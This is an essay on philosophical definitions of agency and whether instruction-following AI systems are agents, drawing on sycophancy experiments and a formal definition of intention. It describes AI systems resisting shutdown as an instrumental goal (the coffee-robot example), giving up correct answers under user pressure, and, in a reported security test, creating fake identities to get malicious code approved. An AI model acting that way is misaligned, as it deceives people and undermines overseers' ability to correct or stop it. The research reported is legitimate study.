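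Suppose Mary is standing at an open gate. Many courses of events, or *histories*, are possible from this moment. In some she shuts the gate and it rains, in others she shuts it and the rain holds off, and in others she walks away. Her options divide the histories into groups. She can choose the group in which the gate is shut, but she can't choose whether it rains. If a is the agent, m the moment, h a history passing through m, and φ what the agent sees to, one widely used version reads:

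[a stit: φ] is true at (m, h) ⇔ φ is true at (m, h′) for every h′ in Choice(a, m, h), and φ is false at (m, h″) for some h″ through m

Choice(a, m, h) is the set of histories that a's choice leaves open. The first half of the definition means that the choice guarantees the result. The second half means that the result wasn't inevitable, so Mary can't see to it that two and two make four. Logicians call this version "deliberative stit", although it doesn't require deliberation.

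The logic doesn't require intention either. In English, "She saw to it that the dog died" suggests that she meant to kill it. In the logic, the sentence is true of anyone whose choice guaranteed the dog's death, even if she fired a gun she thought was empty. Because the logic defines agency by an agent's options rather than her intentions, it also leaves out many deliberate actions that need some luck. A hunter who hits a distant deer on purpose has seen to it only that she fires, not that the deer is hit, if a gust of wind could have carried the bullet wide.

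Stit also doesn't determine which things have options, because its user starts with a list of agents and the choices open to each. Stit is therefore a theory of what agents bring about rather than a test of whether something is an agent.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett keeps beliefs, desires and intentions, but changes what it takes to have them. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or by taking what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. This means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an instrumentalist position, on which it is right to attribute mental states and agency to something when doing so leads to successful predictions.

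Dennett answers the objection that his intentional stance turns everything into an agent. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. But we could already predict this without mentioning beliefs, so attributing them adds nothing. For a dog that wants to get out of a garden, however, the stance gives predictions that nobody could get by studying its muscles.

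Most philosophers who accept the causal theory of action hold that successful predictions aren't enough to show that an animal has a belief. It must have the right internal state, with the right content. This standard is closer to the predictive one than it looks if the predictions must also succeed in unfamiliar situations. A rat that presses a lever because it wants a pellet and one that presses out of habit behave alike until the pellet makes them ill. The intentional stance then leads us to predict that both will press less, which is true only of the first. So a test that philosophers might treat as evidence of an internal state also tests how well the stance works. They can still ask *why* it works for the first rat, and Dennett's critics think that answering this would show what beliefs really are.

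### What the definitions imply about the four cases

Barandiaran and colleagues themselves classify the bacterium. The other entries in the table apply each definition to the cases as described above.

| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Trained dog | Sleepwalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | no | yes | yes | probably |
| Floridi and Sanders | no | yes, if new sensitivity counts as a new rule | yes | yes, over a long enough period |
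| Burge | no | probably | yes | probably |
| Martinelli | doubtful | probably | yes | yes |
| Stit | only if it has options | only if it has options | only if it could stay standing | only if she could stop or turn |
| Dennett | hardly | hardly | only in part | only in part |

Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent but not the thermostat, although both correct departures from some preferred condition. They distinguish the two by what happens when they fail. If the room stays cold, the thermostat is unharmed and only the people in the room suffer. A bacterium that never finds food stops existing. Even a thermostat built with a battery that dies in the cold would fail the individuality condition, because its parts wouldn't make or repair one another.

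An ordinary thermostat is not an agent under Floridi and Sanders's definition, because it does nothing unless the temperature changes and its rules never change. Bacteria such as *E. coli* qualify because they become less sensitive to sugar when it is plentiful, so the same amount no longer has the same effect. This is a change of rule at a level of abstraction that includes only sugar and swimming, but an ordinary change of state at one that includes the molecules inside the cell.

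A sleepwalker can count as an agent under definitions that don't require intention, even though she doesn't know what she is doing. The closest case in *Defining Agency* is a tremor, which is not an action. Unlike a tremor, though, she steers around chairs, and her steps keep her upright and unhurt, which is enough to meet a norm of her own. Burge's definition probably includes her too, because she moves as a coordinated whole. Both results fit the ordinary belief that sleepwalkers do walk. Davidson's criterion doesn't count her walk as an action unless she intends something in her sleep.

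The definitions differ on how training a dog to lie down on command affects its agency. For Floridi and Sanders, the training is evidence of adaptability, since the dog now responds to a word that once meant nothing to it. In the logic of stit, the same training could take away the dog's agency. If the command leaves it no alternative to lying down, it doesn't see to it that it lies down. Dennett's stance gives a similar result because the dog's desires don't predict its response, as it lies down even when it is no longer hungry. His approach still counts the dog as an agent at other times, for instance when it goes looking for its ball.

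### A threshold, a scale or a profile

The definitions also differ in form. A *threshold* definition lists conditions, and anything that meets them all is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues and Floridi and Sanders define agency this way. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) do so up to a point in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They divide systems into those that only react, those that also have a memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose own activity changes their rules. Only systems in the last group can be agents, though not all of them are.

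A *scale* measures how much agency something has. Shepherd's ladder, which runs from paramecia to people, and Martinelli's levels are both rough scales.

A *profile* records several properties separately, without adding them up. Wissuchek and Zschech profile artificial systems on eight dimensions, each running from no agency to an advanced level. Two systems can therefore differ in kind without either having more agency overall.

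Dowty's Proto-Agent cluster fits the profile best, since its properties can occur separately and he set no minimum number that a participant must have. He counted them only to determine which participant becomes the subject of a sentence. For other purposes, a total leaves out which properties a participant has, as with the equal scores for "see" and "enter".

Turning a profile into a scale requires a weight for each property. If x₁ to x₅ record how far something has each of Dowty's properties, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights, its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅. A storm scores higher than someone watching a comet if causation has a large weight, but lower if sentience does. Dowty's theory gives no reason to prefer either set of weights for measuring a capacity to act.

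Some comparisons don't need weights, however. One can count x as at least as much of an agent as y if x has at least as much of every property:

x ≥ y if and only if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every property i

When a shepherd, her dog and the wind each drive sheep into a pen, the only disputed point is whether the dog is willing. Either way, the dog ranks above the wind, because it has every property the wind has and is also sentient, and it ranks no higher than the shepherd. No choice of positive weights for the properties could reverse this order. A person watching a comet, by contrast, cannot be ranked against a storm, because each has a property that the other lacks.

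### Does a scale let in everything?

Agency can come in degrees without everything having a little of it, because a scale can have a zero. Drinks vary in how much alcohol they contain, for example, and water contains none. But the wind would score well on a scale built from Dowty's properties, which include causing things and moving. To give the wind a zero, one would have to leave those two properties out or count them only in things that pass another test, such as controlling their own movements. A scale of agency therefore needs at least one threshold, at the bottom.

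Threshold definitions can also be too broad. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's arms meet the criteria that Floridi and Sanders set. An arm responds to what it touches, can move without being touched, and can change how it responds. One could accept that the arm is an agent, since much of an octopus's nervous system lies in its arms. Anyone who rejects this needs a further condition about wholes and parts, such as Burge's or the individuality condition. An arm can't feed itself, and it soon dies without the rest of the octopus.

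Floridi goes much further in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, where he describes everything as a bundle of data and operations. At that level of abstraction, all informational systems can take the role of agent, whether or not they are alive. This usage is consistent, but it brings back the very broad sense of "agent" in which almost everything has agency.

### Why these properties and not others?

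Anyone who defines agency by a cluster of properties has to explain why each one belongs. Otherwise one could add warm blood or a pleasant voice and get a different ranking. Dowty chose his properties for a grammatical reason, which doesn't carry over to the capacity to act. Independent existence, one of his properties, seems hardly relevant to that capacity, since stones have it too.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that their own list is not ad hoc, because its members depend on one another. Only an individual can have its own norms or be the source of an activity. A system that has to keep rebuilding itself also needs materials from outside, so it eventually has to regulate its interactions with its surroundings. A single kind of organisation thus produces all three properties. This is a better reason to accept the list than its fit with intuitions, but it applies only to things that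 maintain themselves.

Some of Dowty's properties may occur together in animals for a similar reason. An animal that moves about to find food does better if it can perceive where the food is, but perception is of little use unless the animal can direct its movements. Evolution therefore tends to produce perception, movement and control together. Machines don't have to find their own food, so they may have some of these properties without the others. A profile of a machine's properties would then be more informative than the single word "agent".

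### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Thresholds can be criticised for depending on how someone chooses to describe a system. Floridi and Sanders's definition is clearly open to this complaint, since whether a system counts as an agent under it varies with the level of abstraction. The chapter *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises their use of such levels to characterise artificial agents as moral agents, and also finds difficulties with their three criteria. If no level is more correct than any other, the learning thermostat's owners and its engineer can't settle their disagreement by examining the device more closely.

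Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because that would make agency a feature of the perspective and not of the system. But a property can be relative without being a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Floridi and Sanders can likewise hold that a system either meets their criteria or doesn't once the level of abstraction is fixed. The difficulty for their account is that people who ask whether a dog is an agent usually want to know something about the dog that doesn't vary with the level of abstraction.

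Looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem entirely. Kagan and colleagues place on/off thermostats in their lowest class, systems that only react, but place "bang-bang" thermostats, engineers' slang for the same thing, in the next class up. The higher class makes some sense, since many such thermostats switch off only when the room is slightly too warm, so what they do at 20 degrees depends on whether the heating is already on. Whether that counts as memory depends on what one includes in the description. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own definition, because the modeller often decides whether a change counts as modulation or as ordinary interaction.

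Still, borderline cases don't make every boundary arbitrary. Many countries set the voting age at 18, but 17 or 19 would have served almost as well. The line between things that rebuild themselves and things that don't is less arbitrary. It may be blurred for viruses and protocells, but it marks a real difference between a bacterium and a thermostat, and moving it a little would not put them on the same side.

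## Are AI systems that follow instructions agents?

A farmer can tell an AI system to compare three suppliers of motors for her automatic gate and order the cheapest motor that will arrive by Friday, unless it costs more than £300. If she then argues that a more expensive motor would last longer, the system may change the order. Her sheepdog can't do anything like this. But hardly anyone doubts that the dog feels thirst and pain, while many people doubt that the system feels anything.

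Such a system is built around a *language model*, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. For example, a model learns that "A cat is" often continues with "an animal" (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, 2024). Developers then train it to give useful answers and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a payment service. The industry calls the result an "AI agent", but the name doesn't show that it is an agent in the capacity sense, just as calling bleach a cleaning agent doesn't show that bleach can act.

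Dowty was talking about awareness, not feeling, when he mentioned computers alongside intelligent animals. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) see little reason to think that existing AI agents have experiences such as pain and pleasure. They add that people understand very little about what such experiences depend on.

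### Does obeying an order take more than language?

"The farmer ordered the system to find a motor" and "She persuaded it to buy the more expensive one" are both acceptable English. Linguists designed these sentence frames to sort verbs, so the examples show only that English speakers talk about software in this way. Whether the system is an agent depends on whether it does what obeying and being open to persuasion involve.

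Obeying an order means acting because of it. The sailor with numb hands didn't do that when he let go of the rope, but the system does search for a motor because the farmer asked it to. Perhaps nobody has given exactly that order before, so the system has to combine the meanings of the words and fit its steps to them, unlike a dog that lies down out of habit when it hears a word it was drilled on.

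Still, a translation program can also handle new orders. It turns "Order the cheapest motor" into French without ordering anything. Skill with language is therefore separate from obedience, which a dog shows with hardly any language when it lies down on command. The farmer's system has both abilities, because it connects her words with the right steps. But having both doesn't show that the system wants her to have a motor, or wants anything else.

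Persuasion is harder to interpret. Language models learn from text that contains many exchanges in which one person argues and another gives way, so a model might produce "You're right, I'll change the order" simply because it is a likely continuation. If so, we would expect the model to give way to a bad argument, or to no argument at all, about as readily as to a good one.

### Good arguments and mere insistence

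Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this with four small open-weight models. Each model first answered questions on its own, covering popular misconceptions, little-known facts, claims to verify, and multi-step arithmetic problems. The researchers then tried two kinds of reply. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" In the other, the model received a note with relevant evidence, such as a Wikipedia paragraph or, for arithmetic, a human-written solution. They also presented the same note as the user's own opinion.

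The table gives the averages over the four sets of questions, in per cent.

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3-8B came closest to how a reasonable person would respond. On the arithmetic problems, it gave up only 3.9% of its right answers under pressure, but corrected 67.3% of its wrong ones when shown a worked solution. Llama-3.1-8B corrected even more, 79.8%, but it also gave up 87.1% of its right answers when the user merely insisted. Because it changes its answers so easily without an argument, its corrections are poor evidence that it follows arguments.

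We can't subtract the first column's figures from the others, because they cover questions that a model had got right and the other two columns cover questions it had got wrong. The figures also don't distinguish a model that followed the steps of a worked solution from one that copied its answer. Ma and colleagues count a change as rational only if the new answer is correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes a better standard, which is whether the information available at the time supported the change. A driver who follows a reliable map with a single misprint has responded to a good reason, even if she ends up in the wrong village.

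Ma and colleagues also found that the parts of the models involved in giving in to pressure overlapped substantially with the parts involved in accepting evidence. Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at accepting evidence. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on verifying claims, its rate of giving in to pressure fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its rate of correcting wrong answers after a reference note fell by 53.7 points. So these models don't seem to have separate mechanisms for weighing reasons and for pleasing the user.

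Larger, more recent models resist pressure much better. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them with 200 questions and requests. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer or opinion three times, either by just repeating it or by adding a fallacy, such as an appeal to popularity, or an expression of joy or despair. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models adopted the user's answer in only 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, but in 29.7% of those about difficult logic puzzles. Plain repetition worked in 15.0% of conversations overall, and fallacies and emotional appeals worked slightly less often.

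The models adopted the user's answer mainly on puzzles they couldn't solve themselves. On difficult puzzles, they did so in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. Someone who can't solve a puzzle might sensibly defer to a person who sounds sure. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at their maximum reasoning setting, the two models' rates on the difficult puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

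This study gave models only bad arguments, so it couldn't test whether they accept good ones. A model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly on the factual questions. An earlier study, *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), found that objections containing more reasoning persuaded models more often, whether the objections were right or wrong. Most of the models were also more likely to accept a counterargument when a user made it in conversation than when they judged the same two positions neutrally.

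Separating the influence of evidence from that of pressure requires varying both for the same question. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) do this with four versions of a scenario, such as a decision about whether a patient should receive antibiotics. They add relevant evidence, pressure from someone with an interest in the outcome, both, or neither. They then measure the effect of evidence by averaging the change it makes with and without pressure. They found that telling a model to resist pressure sometimes made it move in the opposite direction to the pressure. That isn't responding to reasons either, since being pushed towards a conclusion is no reason to think it false.

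The better models therefore meet part of what "persuade" requires, because what they do often depends on whether there is a good reason to do it. Niederl and Virányi would also require the model to recognise the reason as a reason. Past training could explain a model's response to an argument, as it could explain the dogs' response to an unreliable pointer, and a language model has had far more training. But people also learn from examples which arguments to trust, so an ability that came from training could still be an ability to respond to reasons.

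### Do agents need mental states?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, doubt that AI agents have genuine agency. They start from the common philosophical view that an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons explain its actions, and note that AI systems are not known to have such mental states. They still use the word "agent", but they rank the systems by how much control people hand over to them, from a program that only displays a model's output to a system that writes and runs new code.

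The argument has two weak points. First, if nobody knows whether AI systems have beliefs, then nobody knows whether they meet the requirement, so we can't conclude that they fail it. Mitchell and colleagues allow for this when they call the agency of AI systems "questionable". Second, the requirement is in dispute, since Frankfurt, Hyman and others have given accounts of action on which an agent need not intend anything.

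Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, drop the requirement that an agent's mental states be like a human being's. In their example, a robot may navigate a room and carry out complicated tasks there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. They describe AI agents by four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect the world), the complexity of their goals, and generality (the range of tasks they can do). Their purpose is to help people decide what rules and oversight different systems need. The four properties suit that purpose because a trading program that empties a bank account needs oversight whether or not it has beliefs.

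Mitchell and colleagues could agree with all of this and still say that the robot lacks genuine agency, so the two papers disagree partly about how to use the word "agency". Whether the robot has beliefs is a separate, factual question. Even if it doesn't have human beliefs about a room, it might have simpler ones, as a dog might have beliefs about a cat without having our concept of a cat.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) defines an intentional agent as something that pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how they are to be or ranks the possibilities. On these definitions, he thinks there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as intentional agents. He quotes Levinstein and Herrmann's view that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". A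 model trained only to predict words might develop an accurate picture of the world because such a picture improves its predictions.

There is some evidence that language models represent the world. List describes a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found parts of language models that reliably encoded where places are and when events happened. But the same model may give different users inconsistent answers, which makes it harder to say what it believes. List also argues that describing a system by its algorithm doesn't rule out beliefs and goals, any more than describing a voter's neurons rules out her reasons for her vote.

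List starts from Dennett's intentional stance, but takes the fact that treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well as evidence that it is one, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. List's version leaves more room for us to be wrong than Dennett's does, since further evidence could show that a system we had found it useful to treat as an agent isn't one.

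He also asks whether a system's goals and representations control what it does. A state counts as the cause of an action only if the action would not happen without it and would still happen with it in similar circumstances. Suppose researchers find the internal state that represents the farmer's Friday deadline. If they change it to represent Monday and the system then orders a cheaper motor with slower delivery, the state helps control the purchase. If the order stays the same, the deadline in the system's explanation of its choice may be just part of a plausible story.

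### Profiles and a threshold

Leonard Dung treats intention as one of several dimensions of agency. According to *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026), his profile of agency also includes goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning, and "intentionality" means the ability to act for reasons. A system can therefore have a great deal of efficacy and planning but little or no intention. We can use Dung's profile, like Dowty's cluster, to describe such a system without first deciding whether to call it an agent.

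Chai and Railton list seven capacities of agents. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, predicts the results of its possible actions, chooses among those actions, plans and checks its progress, learns when events don't match its expectations, and does all this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light ranks low on these capacities, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust. A grain of sand in a current doesn't qualify as an agent at all, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

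Like the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set, these capacities depend on one another. For example, a system needs goals to tell which of the results it expects is best, and it can't learn from being wrong unless it has expectations.

Chai and Railton compare these systems with human beings mainly in terms of goals. People form and change their ultimate aims as well as their plans. An AI agent can work out that it needs to check delivery times, but the aim of getting a motor comes from the farmer. This doesn't by itself make the system less of an agent, because an employee who orders the motor is also carrying out someone else's aim. But the employee has other aims, such as getting home by six, and might resign over an order she finds intolerable. People also learn by moving around in a physical world and living with others, and evolution has given them social emotions that AI systems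 don't inherit.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that a profile isn't enough. People rely on machines but trust agents, they argue, so it matters whether a system is an agent or merely resembles one in some respects. They take humans and higher animals as their models. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, on the ways it can act, and on what it has learned and done as an individual. Its actions then change all three. An agent can also develop goals that nobody gave it, as a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack things open with a stone may start trying this on everything it finds.

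Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents by this standard. The most promising exception was a simulated town in which language models controlled the residents. Each resident began with a short description, such as "a pharmacist who loves his family", and then stored memories that affected its later plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these residents might count as genuine agents within the simulation, but they regarded a system that planned and ran real chemical experiments as closer to a tool, because people had set its task and told it how to use its equipment.

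Part of that judgement is now out of date. Chai and Railton report that most modern AI agents have components for memory, planning, tool use and continual adaptation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also objected that people still prescribe what the systems learn and how, but trainers decide what a guide dog learns, and the dog is still an agent by Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard. It is more relevant whether an AI system's own history changes what it aims at. If two copies of a system worked on different farms for a year and came to pursue different goals that nobody had given them, they would be much closer to the threshold than copies that differed only in the facts they had stored.

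The answer is more clearly no under another standard, which requires individuality, asymmetry and norms of one's own. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied these requirements to current language models and concluded that the models aren't agents. A language model doesn't rebuild itself, and it doesn't have to do anything to keep existing, whereas a bacterium has to feed to stay alive.

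Fourie's own typology, published in August 2026, sorts agency by kind instead of amount. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company is a conventional example of collective, legal, non-human agency. Individual, legal, non-human agency is controversial. Animals were the first candidates, and lawyers have usually excluded them because they can't bear duties or pursue a claim. AI systems are now candidates too. The typology is useful for courts, which may have to decide who answers for an AI system's actions even if the system isn't a moral agent. But it doesn't help with the farmer's system, because the law can treat something as an agent without anyone discovering anything about its goals or beliefs.

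### What does a coffee robot intend?

If intention is an empirical matter, we should be able to test for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that applies to software as well as people. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if the outcome were guaranteed. For example, someone who waters her plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were going to grow anyway.

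In formal terms, let π be the plan the agent follows, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, and U what the agent gains. Leaving aside chance and cases with several reasons, the agent intends outcome O if, for some π̂,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O fixed as it would be under π]

E stands for the expected value, calculated from the agent's understanding of the situation. The full definition also requires the set of fixed outcomes to be as small as possible, so that irrelevant outcomes don't count as intended.

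In one example, Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, run the espresso machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. Suppose that delivering coffee has a value of 10 for the robot and that each of the three steps subtracts 1, so its plan has a value of 10 − 3 = 7. If no step is guaranteed to happen without the robot doing it, leaving one out means no coffee, so no alternative is as good. The grinder also makes a noise, which makes no difference to the robot.

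| Guaranteed outcome | Best alternative plan | Value of that plan | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee arrives | do nothing | 10 | yes |
| The beans are there | skip getting beans | 8 | yes |
| The robot stays on | skip preventing a switch-off | 8 | yes |
| The grinder makes a noise | do nothing | 0 | no |

The robot's designer never gave it the goal of staying on, but the robot intends to stay on because it can't deliver coffee if someone switches it off. Staying on is an *instrumental goal*, one pursued as a means to something else. The noise is a side effect. Even if the robot foresaw the noise, it would have no reason to change its plan to guarantee it.

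Real AI systems, and not only imaginary robots, can have instrumental goals. Fourie describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute of Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had not released. The model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to get one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the model created the identities in order to get that approval if it would not have created them had the maintainers been certain to approve the code anyway.

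Nobody can directly observe what a system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. If guaranteeing an outcome changes what the system does, the system intended that outcome. This resembles the experiments in which rats pressed a lever less once they got water without pressing it. One of their examples is a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put a coin in front of the program, it carried on to the end as before, so it hadn't been trying to get the coin. A program trained with coins in different places did change course.

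They tested GPT-4, an older language model, in a similar way. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get him an ambulance. In another test, they gave GPT-4 the goal of getting the user to say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple.

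The behavioural test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for. To guarantee an outcome for a language model, an experimenter changes the prompt, and the new words may affect the answer in other ways.

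A more basic difficulty is distinguishing a change of policy from the same policy applied to a new input. Ward and colleagues mean to detect systems that change their policy when the world changes. A thermostat that switches off when someone warms the room with a stove is only following the same rule with a new input. They argue that GPT-4 does approximately change its policy, because it adapts to what it reads in the prompt, but this depends on treating the prompt as part of the model's world and not simply as its input. The definition also presupposes that the system makes a decision, so it can be used to identify what the coffee robot is aiming at if the robot chooses between plans, but not to show that it chooses.

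### Goals and habits in machines

The second test comes from experiments on rats that had stopped wanting a food. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has used research on goal-directed learning to assess *reinforcement learners*, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. He argues that they can meet the conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can be said to act for reasons.

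The difference between the two kinds of learner is easy to see with a lever. Suppose that pressing it brings a pellet with probability 0.8, and that a pellet is worth 1. One program stores only the value of pressing, which settles at about 0.8. Another stores what pressing leads to and what a pellet is worth, and works out the value when it needs it:

value(press) = P(pellet | press) × value(pellet) = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

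Both programs press the lever. If the pellets become worthless while the lever is out of reach, the second program computes 0.8 × 0 = 0, so its calculation no longer favors pressing. The first still has 0.8 in memory and keeps pressing until experience corrects that value. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes how researchers have used model-free learners, like the first program, to explain habit in animals, and model-based learners, like the second, to explain goal-directed action.

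The same review describes a third kind of program, which stores how often an action will eventually lead to each outcome and multiplies this by what the outcome is now worth. This program also stops pressing when pellets lose their value, although it never looks ahead step by step. A test for looking ahead has to change where the actions lead instead of what the outcomes are worth. So a reinforcement learner could pass the test that lightly trained rats pass and still lack the ability that Butlin considers most important.

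*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two versions of the experiment for language-model agents. After the agent has learned which action earns which outcome, researchers can either set the value of one outcome to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless, which they can't do with a rat. The unannounced version is fairer for comparing machines with animals, because an agent that stops taking the action after being told may only be following what it takes to be an instruction.

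The paper also warns that a program can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little about how it solves them. The researchers therefore want to intervene inside the agent as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also looks at both behaviour and internal activity. It tests whether an agent in a grid still heads for its goal when the layout changes but the task is no harder, and whether the agent's internal activity contains information about the goal. Examining internal activity matters because a system can fail to reach a goal through lack of skill, or behave well while pursuing a different goal.

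### A sheepdog and an AI agent side by side

We can now give a rough profile of both the sheepdog and the farmer's AI agent. The AI agent's entries describe a capable 2026 language-model system that can use tools.

| Property | Sheepdog | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out new, complicated orders | hardly at all | yes |
| Responds to arguments | little evidence | often, but sometimes to insistence too |
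| Adjusts what it does to the outcome | probably, when it isn't acting from habit | yes, in some tests |
| Has aims that nobody gave it | yes | perhaps some instrumental ones |
| Acts to stay alive | yes | no |
| Feels pain and thirst | yes | doubtful |

The dog has more of some properties and the AI agent has more of others, so ranking them requires weighting the properties. Someone who thinks agency is mainly a matter of responding to reasons will put the AI agent first, while someone who thinks it begins with a creature's own needs will put the dog first and may not count the AI agent at all. A ranking wouldn't show how we ought to treat them either, because being an agent doesn't settle moral status. Something might pursue goals without being able to feel, and a newborn baby can suffer before it can do much on purpose.

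The dog and the AI agent differ most clearly when nobody is giving orders. The dog gets up, drinks, looks for its ball and scratches at the door. The AI agent does nothing until a message arrives or a timer starts it. Its developers could set it to check the farm's machinery every hour and buy whatever is needed, and it might then do a great deal without further instructions. But it would still be doing this for the farmer, whereas the dog drinks because it is thirsty.
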